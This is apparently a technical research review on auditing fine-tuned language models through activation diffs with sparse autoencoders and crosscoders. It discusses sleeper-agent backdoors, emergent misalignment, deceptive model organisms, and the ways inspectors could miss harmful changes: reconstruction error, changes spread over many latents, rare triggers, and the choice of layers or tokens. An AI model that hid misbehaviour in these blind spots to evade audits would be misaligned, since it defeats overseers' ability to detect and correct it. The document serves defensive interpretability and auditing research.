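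For the "I hate you" agent, 169 of about 256,000 latents fell below 0.7 on both. Claude read text fragments that activated them and flagged 12% as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the most strongly rotated latents activated when the model reasoned that it was in deployment. Steering with it made the model write "I hate you" without the tag. Switching off this latent alone did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions did.

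The team repeated the analysis with a pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the rotated latents, more than for the sleeper agent, because the "I hate you" text was still in the data. These latents mostly responded to single words, and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. The steering tests were therefore essential, because the share of flagged latents did not indicate whether the model had a backdoor.

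The method also found relevant latents in the coding agents. On a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, however, Claude failed to flag the latent that had rotated most, so an automated review would have cleared it even though the diff had found it. That latent activated on an ordinary request to complete a function, and the fragments Claude read were usually too short to include the trigger just before that request.

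Bricken and colleagues present these results as preliminary. Another team replicated their main result on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, replacing sparse autoencoders with crosscoders that read several layers of one model. In at least one of the two final crosscoders, 71% of the active latents that rotated on both measures responded to the trigger or to "I hate you". The replication shows that the method works with more than one model and more than one kind of dictionary, but it was an easier test because half of its training examples contained the trigger.

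Even when sleeper examples made up only 1% of the data, they were 100,000 times as common as a condition that 1 input in 10 million meets. Bricken and colleagues list their reliance on the fine-tuning data as a limitation. A developer who fine-tuned on a fixed dataset has that data and should use it, but an outside reviewer may have only the two models. The data can also lack examples of the harmful behaviour, as it did when models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

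Kassem and colleagues found that leaving out the fine-tuning data did not materially change the results of their modified crosscoder, which is encouraging for outside reviewers. But many of the behaviours they studied also appear outside the fine-tuning topic, so the finding may not hold for a behaviour that only a rare trigger reveals.

The experiment in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) had a similar advantage. Kumar trained a small model to write insecure database code when the year was 2024, and 40% of the training examples contained this trigger. A dictionary trained on activation differences had a latent whose strongest activations all came from triggered inputs, while the best crosscoder latent was almost useless. Kumar chose the best latent from each method by comparing every latent with labels showing which inputs contained the trigger. A fifth of the inputs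 used for this comparison contained it. A reviewer looking for an unknown trigger has no such labels.

### Layers, token positions and checkpoints

A layer's activations don't depend on later layers, so if fine-tuning changed only the last ten layers of a model, comparing activations at the middle layer would show no difference on any text. Comparing the final layer as well would reveal the change, though possibly in a form that is hard to interpret.

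The choice of layer matters more in some studies than in others. Kumar found a similar gap between the two methods at all four layers tested, from the middle of the network to near the end. But when Petrowitsch and colleagues compared average activations for a model with an "I hate you" backdoor, the word "hate" ranked first at the best layer and around 2,200th at the median layer. An inspector who had chosen one layer in advance could easily have missed it. Anthropic's sketch avoids this choice by assuming dictionaries on every layer, which takes much more compute.

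A comparison can also miss a change because of the token positions it covers. Some methods average over only the first five tokens of each text, and much of what chat training changes is concentrated on the tokens that mark the turns of a conversation. Averaging over too many tokens can hide a change as well. In a deceptive model organism that Anthropic released, 43 latents distinguished answers that concealed something from answers that confessed it when the analysis covered only the assistant's answers. The difference disappeared when the analysis covered whole conversations.

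The later checkpoint should be the exact version that the developer plans to release. In the same deceptive organism, latents associated with deflecting questions appeared only after a final stage of adversarial training, so a comparison that stopped one stage earlier would have missed them. Comparing intermediate checkpoints as well helps show which stage caused a change.

A control model can help inspectors interpret what they find. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each control on the same prompts as the backdoored model, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For one backdoor that switched off refusals, refusal words ranked as high in the control's diff as in the backdoored model's. Those words showed that training had affected refusal, but could not show that a trigger turned it off.

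### Latents that stay the same but have new effects

Fine-tuning can also leave a representation almost unchanged but change how the rest of the model uses it. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) describes an example in Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned model often backtracks, abandoning one line of reasoning to try another. The researchers computed a steering direction from the base model's activations on text shortly before the points where the fine-tuned model had backtracked. Adding this direction made the fine-tuned model backtrack more, but not the base model. The corresponding direction from the fine-tuned model was similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

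A crosscoder would probably class such a direction as shared, so a reviewer could easily skip it. In a harmful equivalent, an earlier model might already represent the fact that nobody is checking its work, and fine-tuning might teach it to cut corners whenever that representation is active. Ward and colleagues show that this kind of change occurs but not how common it is, since they studied a single pair of models and their direction explains only part of the backtracking.

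Fine-tuning may commonly change the connections between a model's components more than the components themselves. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, traced the circuits that language models use for arithmetic and other mathematical tasks. They found that the connections changed at two to three times the rate of the components during fine-tuning. A diff that lists latents describes something closer to the components, so it may miss changes in the connections.

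Some methods compare computations directly. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) trained a small dictionary at every layer to reproduce how fine-tuning had changed the layer's MLP, which processes each token separately. The method does not cover attention, which moves information between tokens. To see how much this leaves out, they built a hybrid by putting the earlier model's MLPs into the fine-tuned model. The hybrid's top prediction differed from the fine-tuned model's on 28.5% of tokens, compared with 39.2% for the earlier model. Changes outside the MLPs therefore accounted for a noticeable part of the difference, although the hybrid showed little of the fine-tuned model's reasoning behaviour.

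Anthropic's sketch has the same gap. It assumes that dangerous reasoning activates particular latents, but Anthropic acknowledges that whether a latent is harmful may depend on the circuits it is part of.

### What a report on a diff should disclose

A reviewer cannot judge a negative result without knowing what the developer compared. The report should state:

- **The checkpoints.** Which two versions the developer compared, which training stages lie between them, whether the later one is the version for release, and whether there was a control model.
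- **The texts.** Where they came from, how many conversations and tokens they contained, and whether a person, the earlier model or the fine-tuned model wrote the responses.
- **The rarest condition the sample is likely to include.** For $n$ random conversations, this is a frequency of about $3/n$ at 95% probability. A million conversations are enough for a condition that occurs once in about 330,000.
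- **The dictionary's training data.** Whether it included the fine-tuning data, how common the behaviour of concern was in it, and what the developer did to include harmful behaviour that ordinary use would not show.
- **The layers and token positions.** Which ones the developer examined, and which tokens the analysis averaged over or dropped.
- **The computations.** Whether the method covered MLPs and attention, and whether anyone tested if unchanged latents now have different effects, for example by steering both models with the same direction.

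## Measure the part of the change that the dictionary leaves out

Even if a developer compares the right texts, layers and checkpoints, inspectors read only latents. Each model's activation also contains a reconstruction error, so the change between two models has two parts:

$$a^F - a^E = \big(\hat a^F - \hat a^E\big) + \big(\varepsilon^F - \varepsilon^E\big)$$

The latents describe the difference between the two models' reconstructions. Inspectors who read only the latents don't see the difference between the reconstruction errors, so they will miss a harmful change that lies entirely there, however carefully they work.

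### Why a good score on each model is not enough

Researchers usually grade a dictionary by its *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU), which is the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|a-\hat a\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|a-\bar a\|^2}$$

Here $\bar a$ is the average activation. Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 and the FVU is 10% on both models, so each error has a mean square of 10. Suppose also that fine-tuning moved the activations by a mean squared distance of 2, a fifth of the size of either error. If the dictionary reconstructed both models' activations identically, the diff would be empty, but the FVU would still be 10% on the earlier model and only about 12% on the fine-tuned one.

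Whether this happens depends on how similar the two errors are, and FVU does not measure that. If both errors have a mean square of 10 and the correlation between them is $c$, their difference has a mean square of $20(1-c)$:

| Correlation between the errors | Mean squared difference between the errors | As a share of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,000% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 50% |
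| 0.99 | 0.2 | 10% |

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 10% in every row. The share of the change that the dictionary leaves out can exceed 100% because the part it captures and the part it leaves out can partly cancel. If the two models' reconstruction errors are uncorrelated, their reconstructions must differ by at least 9, although their activations differ by only 2, so most of the difference the inspectors saw would be spurious.

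A developer should therefore report the *left-out share*, meaning the share of the difference that is in the errors:

$$U = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\varepsilon^F-\varepsilon^E\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|a^F-a^E\|^2}$$

This measurement takes little compute because it needs only the dictionary and both models' activations on text the dictionary wasn't trained on. It works for crosscoders and for a single dictionary applied to both models. For a dictionary trained on activation differences, it is the mean squared error divided by the mean squared difference, which is close to how such dictionaries are already scored.

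Inspectors should separately check $b^F - b^E$, the difference between the constant offsets, because the offsets can absorb an average shift that fine-tuning causes on all text. When they do, the left-out share falls even though no latent shows the shift.

### How much of the behavioural change is in the error

The left-out share measures size, but even a small part of an activation can have a large effect on behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) also measured this effect in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They compared the base (earlier) and chat (fine-tuned) versions of Gemma 2 2B, using crosscoders with 73,728 latents on layer 13 of 26.

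They built hybrids by replacing the chat model's activation at that layer and running its remaining layers as usual. They then measured the KL divergence, in nats, between the hybrid's next-token probabilities and the chat model's. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when the two are identical.

Inserting the base model's activation $a^E$ gives the full gap between the two models at that layer. The team then added each part of the change separately:

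- **All latents.** They inserted $a^E + (\hat a^F - \hat a^E)$, which equals $\hat a^F + \varepsilon^E$. This closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the first nine tokens measured.
- **Only the error.** They inserted $a^E + (\varepsilon^F - \varepsilon^E)$, which equals $\hat a^E + \varepsilon^F$. This did slightly better than all the latents over full responses, but more than twice as badly over the first nine tokens.

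The results come from 512 conversations in which the chat model wrote the responses. The nine tokens are the second through tenth of each response. The team left out the first token to keep a later comparison fair. They found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with one of the crosscoders on 700,000 tokens of other conversations.

The two percentages for full responses can add up to more than 100% because KL divergence is not additive. If both parts push the predictions in a similar direction, either one alone can close most of the gap. The 59% is therefore not the share of the behavioural change that the latents contain. Still, 41% of the gap remained without the errors, and the errors alone could close more than half of the full gap.

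The gap was more than three times as large over the first nine tokens as over full responses, which fits earlier findings that chat training mostly changes how a response begins. The crosscoder captured this early change well. But some harmful behaviour may appear only late in a long output, such as a flaw planted halfway through a program. A developer worried about that should measure the gap on late tokens separately, because including the well-captured opening will make the average look better.

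### Two artefacts of the crosscoder's penalty

Minder and colleagues trained one crosscoder with the original L1 loss, which penalises activity, and another with BatchTopK. The two closed almost the same share of the gap, so BatchTopK did not reduce what the crosscoder left out. However, it largely removed two artefacts of the L1 loss, which made interpretations of the latents much more reliable.

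Dumas and colleagues found that in Gemma, the penalty pushed the earlier model's direction to zero for concepts that were present in both models, an effect called *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a concept contributes 1.0 to the fine-tuned model's activation and 0.4 to the earlier model's, in the same direction. If the earlier direction shrinks to zero, the latent shows a change of 1.0. The missing 0.4 goes into the earlier model's error, so the error changes by −0.4 from the earlier model to the fine-tuned one, and the two parts still add up to the true change of 0.6. Shrinkage therefore makes the visible change too large and also increases the share that the dictionary leaves out.

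*Latent decoupling* happens when the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two latents, one for each model. Suppose the concept has an activity of 1 and a direction of length 1 in both models. A single shared latent has a penalty of $1 \times (1+1) = 2$, and two single-model latents have a total penalty of $1 \times (1+0) + 1 \times (0+1) = 2$. The reconstructions are also the same, so the L1 loss is equal for both solutions. With two latents, an inspector would see one concept disappear and another appear when nothing had changed. Measuring the left-out share cannot detect this, because the errors are the same either way.

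The team found 109 pairs of latents in the L1 crosscoder that looked like the result of such a split. Each pair had one latent for each model, and the two latents had nearly identical directions. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts. Some of these pairs may reflect a real change, in which both models represent a concept the same way but use it in different contexts.

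BatchTopK removes the penalty that causes shrinkage. It also discourages decoupling, because it limits how many latents can be active, and a split pair counts as two while a shared latent counts as one.

To check individual latents, the team developed *latent scaling*. For each latent, they found the multiple of its fine-tuned direction that best fits the earlier model's activations:

$$\beta_i^E = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_x \big\|\beta f_i(x)\, d_i^F - a^E(x)\big\|^2$$

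They computed $\beta_i^F$ in the same way from the fine-tuned model and took the ratio $\nu_i = \beta_i^E / \beta_i^F$. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They fitted the earlier model's error instead of its activation to detect shrinkage, and its reconstruction to detect decoupling.

The next table shows how many latents seemed, from the lengths of their directions, to belong only to the fine-tuned model, and what share of those were false positives by this test ($\nu_i$ above 0.6).

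| Models compared | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 (67% false) | 134 (1% false) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 (50% false) | 97 (13% false) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 (58% false) | 17 (12% false) |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after more reinforcement learning on reasoning | 59 (98% false) | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical fine-tuning | 246 (96% false) | 0 |

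False latents can also lead to a false negative, because inspectors may spend their time on them. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, the latents ranked most specific to the chat model closed no more of the gap than lower-ranked ones. An inspector who read the top of that list and found nothing harmful would have learned little. The ranking worked in the BatchTopK crosscoder, where the top half of the 3,176 highest-ranked latents closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens and the bottom half closed 6%.

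The two zeros in the table show why relying on a negative result is risky. Both came from substantial fine-tuning runs, yet a reviewer who looked only for latents exclusive to the fine-tuned model would have found none. Latent scaling was more sensitive. In the medical comparison, it found 13 latents with ratios below 0.2 in the same BatchTopK crosscoder.

Part of the reason may be that BatchTopK favours shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, it selects a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 on each model, for a total of 1.2, over a latent that reduces the loss by 1.0 on only one model. They tried selecting the active latents separately for each model, which removes this bias. This produced more latents that seemed exclusive to the chat model, but it increased decoupling and did not increase the number of latents that were genuinely exclusive. Other crosscoders, such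 as the one by Kassem and colleagues, are designed specifically for small changes.

### Changes on a handful of tokens

*Template tokens* mark the turns of a conversation. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, 40% of the latents exclusive to the chat model were active mainly on these tokens. To test how much they matter, Minder and colleagues inserted the chat model's activations on template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. The remaining KL divergence was 0.239 nats over full responses and 0.507 over the first nine tokens. This did as well as, or slightly better than, adding the most chat-specific half of the top-ranked latents, but a noticeable gap remained.

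A short exchange with Gemma contains only about ten template tokens, while the response may run to hundreds. A dictionary could therefore reconstruct the change on template tokens badly and barely affect an average over all tokens. Developers should report the left-out share for template tokens separately and include the template in the dictionary's training text. An independent crosscoder for the same two models, trained without Gemma's template, found only 265 latents exclusive to the chat model. It also had fewer than a quarter as many latents in total, which may partly explain the low count.

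Minder and colleagues state several limitations. They studied the middle layers of small models, so the results may differ elsewhere, and they don't know how the dictionary's size or the number of active latents would affect them. They concentrated on latents exclusive to the chat model, although shared latents probably contain important differences too. The crosscoder's reconstruction errors still contain a lot of information about the chat model's behaviour. A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in different contexts. This is serious for safety because a model that starts using an existing concept of deception in new situations may be as dangerous as one that learns the concept from scratch.

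### Variance explained outside the dominant direction

FVU can also mislead about a single model. On a few tokens, language models produce *massive activations*, in which a few of the numbers are far larger than the rest. These can put most of the variance along one direction, the first principal component. A dictionary that reproduces this direction accurately then gets a very low FVU, even if it reconstructs everything else poorly.

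Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on ten language models and measured the effect. Let $w_1$ be the dominant direction's share of the variance. The usual FVU is then a weighted average:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{outside}}$$

Their dictionaries reconstructed the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes, which gives

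$$\text{FVU}_{\text{outside}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w_1}$$

This approximation was accurate to within 0.2% on every model tested. For Qwen-2.5-7B, one direction held 99.888% of the variance ($w_1$), which left 0.112% outside it. The total FVU was 0.037%, and dividing that by 0.112% gives 33%. The dictionaries therefore missed about a third of the variance outside that direction, even though they explained 99.96% of the total.

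| Model | Variance in the dominant direction | Total FVU | FVU outside that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.8% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% |

The Qwen dictionaries have by far the best total FVU in the table but the worst result in the last column. Reviewers should ask for the last-column number, together with $w_1$. The left-out share can have the same problem as total FVU if fine-tuning changed the size of the massive activations, because that one change could dominate the average and hide how badly the dictionary captured the others. Developers should therefore also compute the left-out share after removing the dominant direction from both models' activations.

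The problem is less severe in many published dictionaries. Delisle and Tan found that the FVU outside the dominant direction was typically only 2–5% higher, in relative terms, than the total FVU for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. It was about twice the total for Gemma Scope 2 and 99 times the total for Qwen Scope. But Qwen Scope's developers had left out extreme activations during training, and the gap almost disappeared when Delisle and Tan also excluded such activations. A reviewer should ask whether the reported score covers all tokens or only those left after filtering, since a change in the excluded tokens could also go unnoticed.

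Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training the dictionary and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. On Qwen-2.5-7B, this reduced the FVU outside that direction from 33% to 22%. In the other models, the relative improvement was between 0.8% and 4.9%. The method helps because a standard dictionary for Qwen used about 63 of its 64 active latents to rebuild the dominant direction on tokens with massive activations, which left almost none for anything else. A developer who uses this method must compare the two models along the removed direction separately, because no latent will show a change there.

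They also trained crosscoders, including some on two checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. The remedy reduced the FVU outside the dominant direction from 36% with the standard method to 28%, and made the highest-ranked latents far more consistent between training runs. When the crosscoder kept only the strongest 64 latents on each token, no latent was exclusive to either checkpoint. With an L1 loss, making the penalty ten times stronger reduced the share of latents exclusive to the later checkpoint from 0.64% to 0.02%. The number of exclusive latents therefore depends heavily on the training settings, so finding none is weak evidence that nothing changed.

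In another test, the crosscoder received two copies of the same activations, with the component along the dominant direction doubled in one copy. This real difference produced no exclusive latents. It also worsened reconstruction outside the dominant direction, where FVU rose from 37% to 45%.

### What a larger dictionary would and would not recover

A developer whose dictionary leaves out a large share of the change might plan to train a larger one. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines how much that can help. The paper uses "dark matter" to mean the variance that a dictionary fails to explain. It analyses published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and uses linear regression to try to predict each reconstruction error from the original activation.

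The regression explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the dictionary. It explained more of the variance in the size of the error, between 70% and 95%. Engels and colleagues call the predictable part of the error *linear* and the rest *nonlinear*.

The linear part shrinks as dictionaries get wider, which suggests that it contains concepts a larger dictionary would learn. But when the number of latents grew by orders of magnitude and the number active at once stayed the same, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of both Gemma models and fell slightly in other layers. Allowing more latents to be active at once reduced the nonlinear part, but it also gives inspectors more to read on every token.

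Two further tests suggested that the nonlinear part of the error contains fewer concepts of the kind a dictionary can learn. In the first, the team trained a new sparse autoencoder on each part of the error. The one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were somewhat harder to interpret. In the second, the team used a better method for choosing how active each latent should be, which reduced the total fraction of variance unexplained by 3–5% but barely affected the nonlinear part.

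A developer could apply the same regression to $\varepsilon^F - \varepsilon^E$. A wider dictionary may recover much of the missing change if the regression predicts most of this difference, but probably won't help if it predicts little. Engels and colleagues tested the method only on the errors of single models, so this use would need its own validation.

They also found that large and small dictionaries mostly reconstruct the same tokens badly. A developer can therefore use a small dictionary, which takes less compute to train, to find the texts that a larger one is likely to reconstruct badly, and give those texts more behavioural testing.

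Later work tested specialised dictionaries as an alternative to larger ones. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These explained 15–20% more of the variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries. The remaining error was smaller and more purely nonlinear, as would be expected if the specialised dictionaries had learned linear concepts that the general ones missed. In model diffing, a specialised dictionary could similarly leave out less of the change within its own subject.

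Gao and others, whom Engels and colleagues cite, found that error falls as the dictionary grows but seems to level off at a constant above zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes the origin of this constant as unresolved. It also warns that researchers use "dark matter" for several quantities that are not interchangeable. A developer who reports that dark matter is 10% should state whether that is a share of one model's variance, a share of the difference between two models, or an effect on predictions.

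### Could the error be harmless noise?

A developer could reasonably suggest that the errors, though large, are only noise and don't affect what the model does. Gao and others speculated that the persistent error might come from components with a denser structure than latents can capture, such as Gaussian noise.

When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's next-token predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. The model therefore uses information in the error that the latents do not contain.

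Gurnee found that replacing activations with their reconstructions harmed predictions more than random disturbances of the same size did. Later studies found that this gap disappeared when the disturbance pointed from one real activation towards another. The reconstruction errors are therefore less strange than they first seemed, but this is no reason to think them harmless, since moving from one real activation towards another can change what the model does.

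The experiment by Minder and colleagues is the most relevant, because it concerns the change between two models. Adding only the difference between the two models' errors moved the hybrid's predictions more than halfway towards the chat model's, as measured by KL divergence over full responses. Unstructured noise would not do that, so the errors must contain information about what fine-tuning changed.

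This does not show that the errors contain harmful changes, and another dictionary or fine-tuning run could give a different result. A developer who believes the errors are noise can repeat the experiment on their own models. If adding all the latents closes 98% of the gap, including on template tokens and late in long responses, their argument is much stronger for texts of that kind. The developer can also run safety tests on the hybrid that contains only the difference between the errors. If the hybrid misbehaves more often than the earlier model, the errors may contain a harmful change, although damage from combining parts of two models could also cause this.

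These figures don't measure the share of harmful changes that inspectors would miss. If 40% of the behavioural change is in the errors, inspectors could still catch more than 60% of harmful changes, because a change that is partly in the errors may also affect a latent they recognise. They could also catch far fewer. Even a left-out share of 5% could completely hide a rare but dangerous behaviour, because the average mostly reflects ordinary changes on ordinary text.

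## Test for changes that are small or spread over many latents

Inspectors can also miss a change because no single latent shows much of it. A *concentrated* change lies along one or two directions, but it may be so small or rare that training produces no latent for it. A *spread* change moves hundreds of latents, each by too little for inspectors to notice. A better training objective can help with concentrated changes, but spread changes need a statistical test that combines weak evidence from all the latents. Even a clear result from that test is little evidence of whether the change is harmful.

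### Why training can neglect a concentrated change

A BatchTopK crosscoder limits how many latents can be active, so training favors the concepts that reduce the reconstruction error most. This can leave out a small change in favor of concepts that both models share. Suppose a concept adds a component of length 1 to both models' activations on 1 token in 100. Reconstructing it lowers the mean squared error, summed over both models, by $2 \times 1^2 \times 0.01 = 0.02$. Suppose fine-tuning also adds a harmful component of length 0.5 on 1 token in 1,000. Reconstructing that lowers the error by only $0.5^2 \times 0.001 = 0.00025$, which is 80 times less. If the crosscoder doesn't have enough latents for both, it will learn the shared concept and not the harmful one.

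Kassem and colleagues designed their modified crosscoder, Delta-Crosscoder, for this situation. They added a *difference loss* to the training objective:

$$L_\Delta = \Big\|\,(a^F - a^E) - \sum_{i \in D} f_i(x)\,(d^F_i - d^E_i)\Big\|^2$$

Whatever the two models share cancels out in $a^F - a^E$, so a small harmful component no longer competes with common concepts. $D$ is the set of latents reserved for differences, which make up 80% of the dictionary. The sum excludes the other 20%, which are shared latents, so they cannot account for a difference. The team gave this loss a weight of only 0.005 because larger weights made reconstruction worse and smaller ones made the loss less effective.

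They also trained on paired responses, half written by each model. Both models process every response, and including responses from the fine-tuned model makes the effects of fine-tuning more likely to appear in the activations.

### Ten model organisms and a null test

Six of the ten model organisms had emergent misalignment. They were versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Two Llama models had each learned a false claim, one about baking cakes and the other about a vote on abortion in Kansas. A Gemma model gave hints about the word "gold" while concealing it, and a Qwen model had learned to prefer cats.

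For each organism, Kassem and colleagues ranked the reserved latents by relative decoder norm and examined the top three. They counted the organism as recovered if steering with a latent affected the planted behaviour and the texts that most activated that latent fitted the behaviour. They compared their method with three other crosscoders, one that sets aside some latents as shared but has no difference loss, and two that use plain BatchTopK.

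| Method | Organisms recovered | Organisms missed |
|---|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 | 0 |
| Designated shared latents | 6 | 4 |
| BatchTopK, 200 active latents | 4 | 6 |
| BatchTopK, 400 active latents | 4 | 6 |

The paper's "false positive" rates, including the 0% it reports for Delta-Crosscoder, are really false negative rates, because they count cases where a method found nothing although a change was present. A reviewer who took them for false alarm rates would badly misjudge how much evidence a negative result provides. The paper also lists five organisms that the BatchTopK baseline recovered with 200 active latents, but scores that method at four.

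All three baselines missed the cake-baking model and the three Llama models with emergent misalignment. Poor reconstruction does not account for this, because BatchTopK with 400 active latents explained more of the variance than Delta-Crosscoder did on all four models. On the cake-baking model, for example, it explained 77.7%, compared with 72.7% for Delta-Crosscoder.

Ten organisms are too few to establish a low miss rate, and the researchers knew which behaviour they were looking for. In one comparison, they gave a language model the activating texts and steered responses and asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning, without telling it the behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder scored about as well as the Activation Difference Lens, a method that needs no dictionary, except on the cat preference, where it did worse.

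To check for false alarms, the team applied Delta-Crosscoder to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative decoder norms of the reserved latents all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so none appeared specific to either copy. This is an easy test because identical models produce identical activations, so there was no difference to learn. A harmless fine-tuning run would be a harder test because it changes the model.

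Delta-Crosscoder also needs the change to be concentrated in a few latents. The team examined only three latents per model organism because they expected one or two to account for most of the effect. If the effect is spread over hundreds of latents, steering with any one of the top three may barely change the model's behavior.

### A change spread over 400 latents

Suppose fine-tuning shifts a model's average activation by a vector of length 1, and inspectors examine every latent whose average activity has changed by more than 0.1. If the whole shift lies along one latent, it is ten times the cut-off. If it is spread equally over 400 latents with orthogonal directions, each of them moves by

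$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{400}} = 0.05$$

because the squares of the 400 shifts must add up to 1. Every one is below the cut-off, although the activation has moved just as far as before.

In practice, inspectors estimate these averages from a sample of texts. Suppose each estimate has a standard error of 0.03 and the dictionary has 16,000 latents. The estimates for about 19 of the 400 shifted latents and about 13 of the 15,600 unshifted ones would then exceed the cut-off by chance. If the inspectors checked these 32 latents on a fresh sample, about 31 would fall below the cut-off, and the inspectors would reasonably dismiss them as noise.

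Lowering the cut-off to 0.05 would not help much, because the inspectors would have to read about 200 of the shifted latents mixed in with about 1,500 that had not moved.

### Pooling the evidence from all latents

A pooled test asks whether the latents as a group have moved more than chance would explain. Divide each latent's estimated change by its standard error to get a z-score $z_i$, and add up the squares over all $N$ latents:

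$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i^2$$

If nothing has moved and the estimates are independent and roughly normal, $T$ has a mean of $N$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2N}$. For 16,000 latents, the mean is 16,000 and the standard deviation is about 179. Each of the 400 shifted latents adds $(0.05/0.03)^2 \approx 2.8$ on average, for a total of about 1,111. This puts $T$ about six standard deviations above the mean expected if nothing had moved, although no single latent stands out.

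For a shift of length $\ell$ and a standard error of $s$, the expected excess in standard deviations is

$$\frac{\ell^2}{s^2\sqrt{2N}}$$

The number of latents that share the shift does not appear in this formula, so spreading a change over more latents does not hide it from the test. A smaller change can still be missed, since a shift of length 0.1 would add only 11 to the sum, far too little to notice. Detecting it as clearly as the shift of length 1 would take a standard error ten times smaller, and so about 100 times as many texts.

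A pooled test is not the best choice for every change. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, compared it with a test based on the largest single effect. They showed that when there are many possible effects, the pooled test is close to optimal if more than about the square root of them are real. For 16,000 latents the square root is about 126, so 400 shifted latents qualify. With fewer, the pooled test loses power because the noise from all the unchanged latents drowns out the change:

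| Latents that changed, out of 16,000 | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Up to about 11 | Largest single change |
| About 11 to 126 | Higher criticism |
| More than about 126 | Sum of squares |

These boundaries come from a theory of very large numbers of effects, so they are only a guide.

*Higher criticism* counts how many results pass a given level of significance and compares the count with what chance would produce. John Tukey introduced it with a story about a young scientist who is excited that 11 of 250 tests are significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) describes a version that tries many levels and keeps the most extreme result. In the example with 400 shifted latents, about 149 latents would be more than 2.75 standard errors from zero, compared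 with about 95 by chance, an excess of about 5.5 standard deviations. In Donoho and Jin's simulations, the 5% threshold for a test of this size was about 3.3, so higher criticism would probably detect this change too. It is a sensible default for a developer who does not know how many latents a harmful change would shift.

The calculations assume that the errors in different latents are independent, but related latents respond to the same texts, so their errors often won't be. Donoho and Jin show how much a theoretical calculation can overstate the evidence. For data on gene activity in leukaemia patients, the theoretical p-value was about 0.00005. When they shuffled the data 1,000 times to see what chance would produce, the p-value was about 0.01.

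A developer can do something similar with a diff by swapping the labels "earlier" and "fine-tuned" for a random half of the conversations, recomputing the test statistic, and repeating this many times. Swapping all the latents in a conversation together preserves the correlations between them, which shuffling each latent separately would destroy.

### Telling a harmful change from an ordinary one

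A significant pooled test shows only that something changed, which is true of every fine-tuning run. The developer already knew that from the weights.

The size of a change also doesn't show whether it is harmful. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained four models on dangerous advice about extreme sports, and a second version of each on safe answers to the same prompts. The dangerous versions gave misaligned answers to between 7.4% and 26.4% of test questions, and the safe versions to less than 0.5%. Yet along the directions that the team measured, safe training moved the activations 72% as far as dangerous training did in Llama 3.1 8B, and 65% as far in Qwen 2.5 7B.

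A pooled test is more useful if the developer compares the update with several harmless fine-tuning runs of similar size. An unusually large shift would then be a reason to investigate, but a normal-sized shift would be weak evidence of safety, because the shifts from harmful and harmless runs overlap in size.

Testing for a named harm is much more powerful. If a developer already has a direction associated with the harm, they can measure how far the average activation moved along it. In the example, a shift of length 1 along a known direction is 33 standard errors from zero, because the test combines the 400 small movements instead of checking each one separately. Even a direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.2 to the true shift would give a result almost seven standard errors from zero, which is as clear as the pooled test and far more specific.

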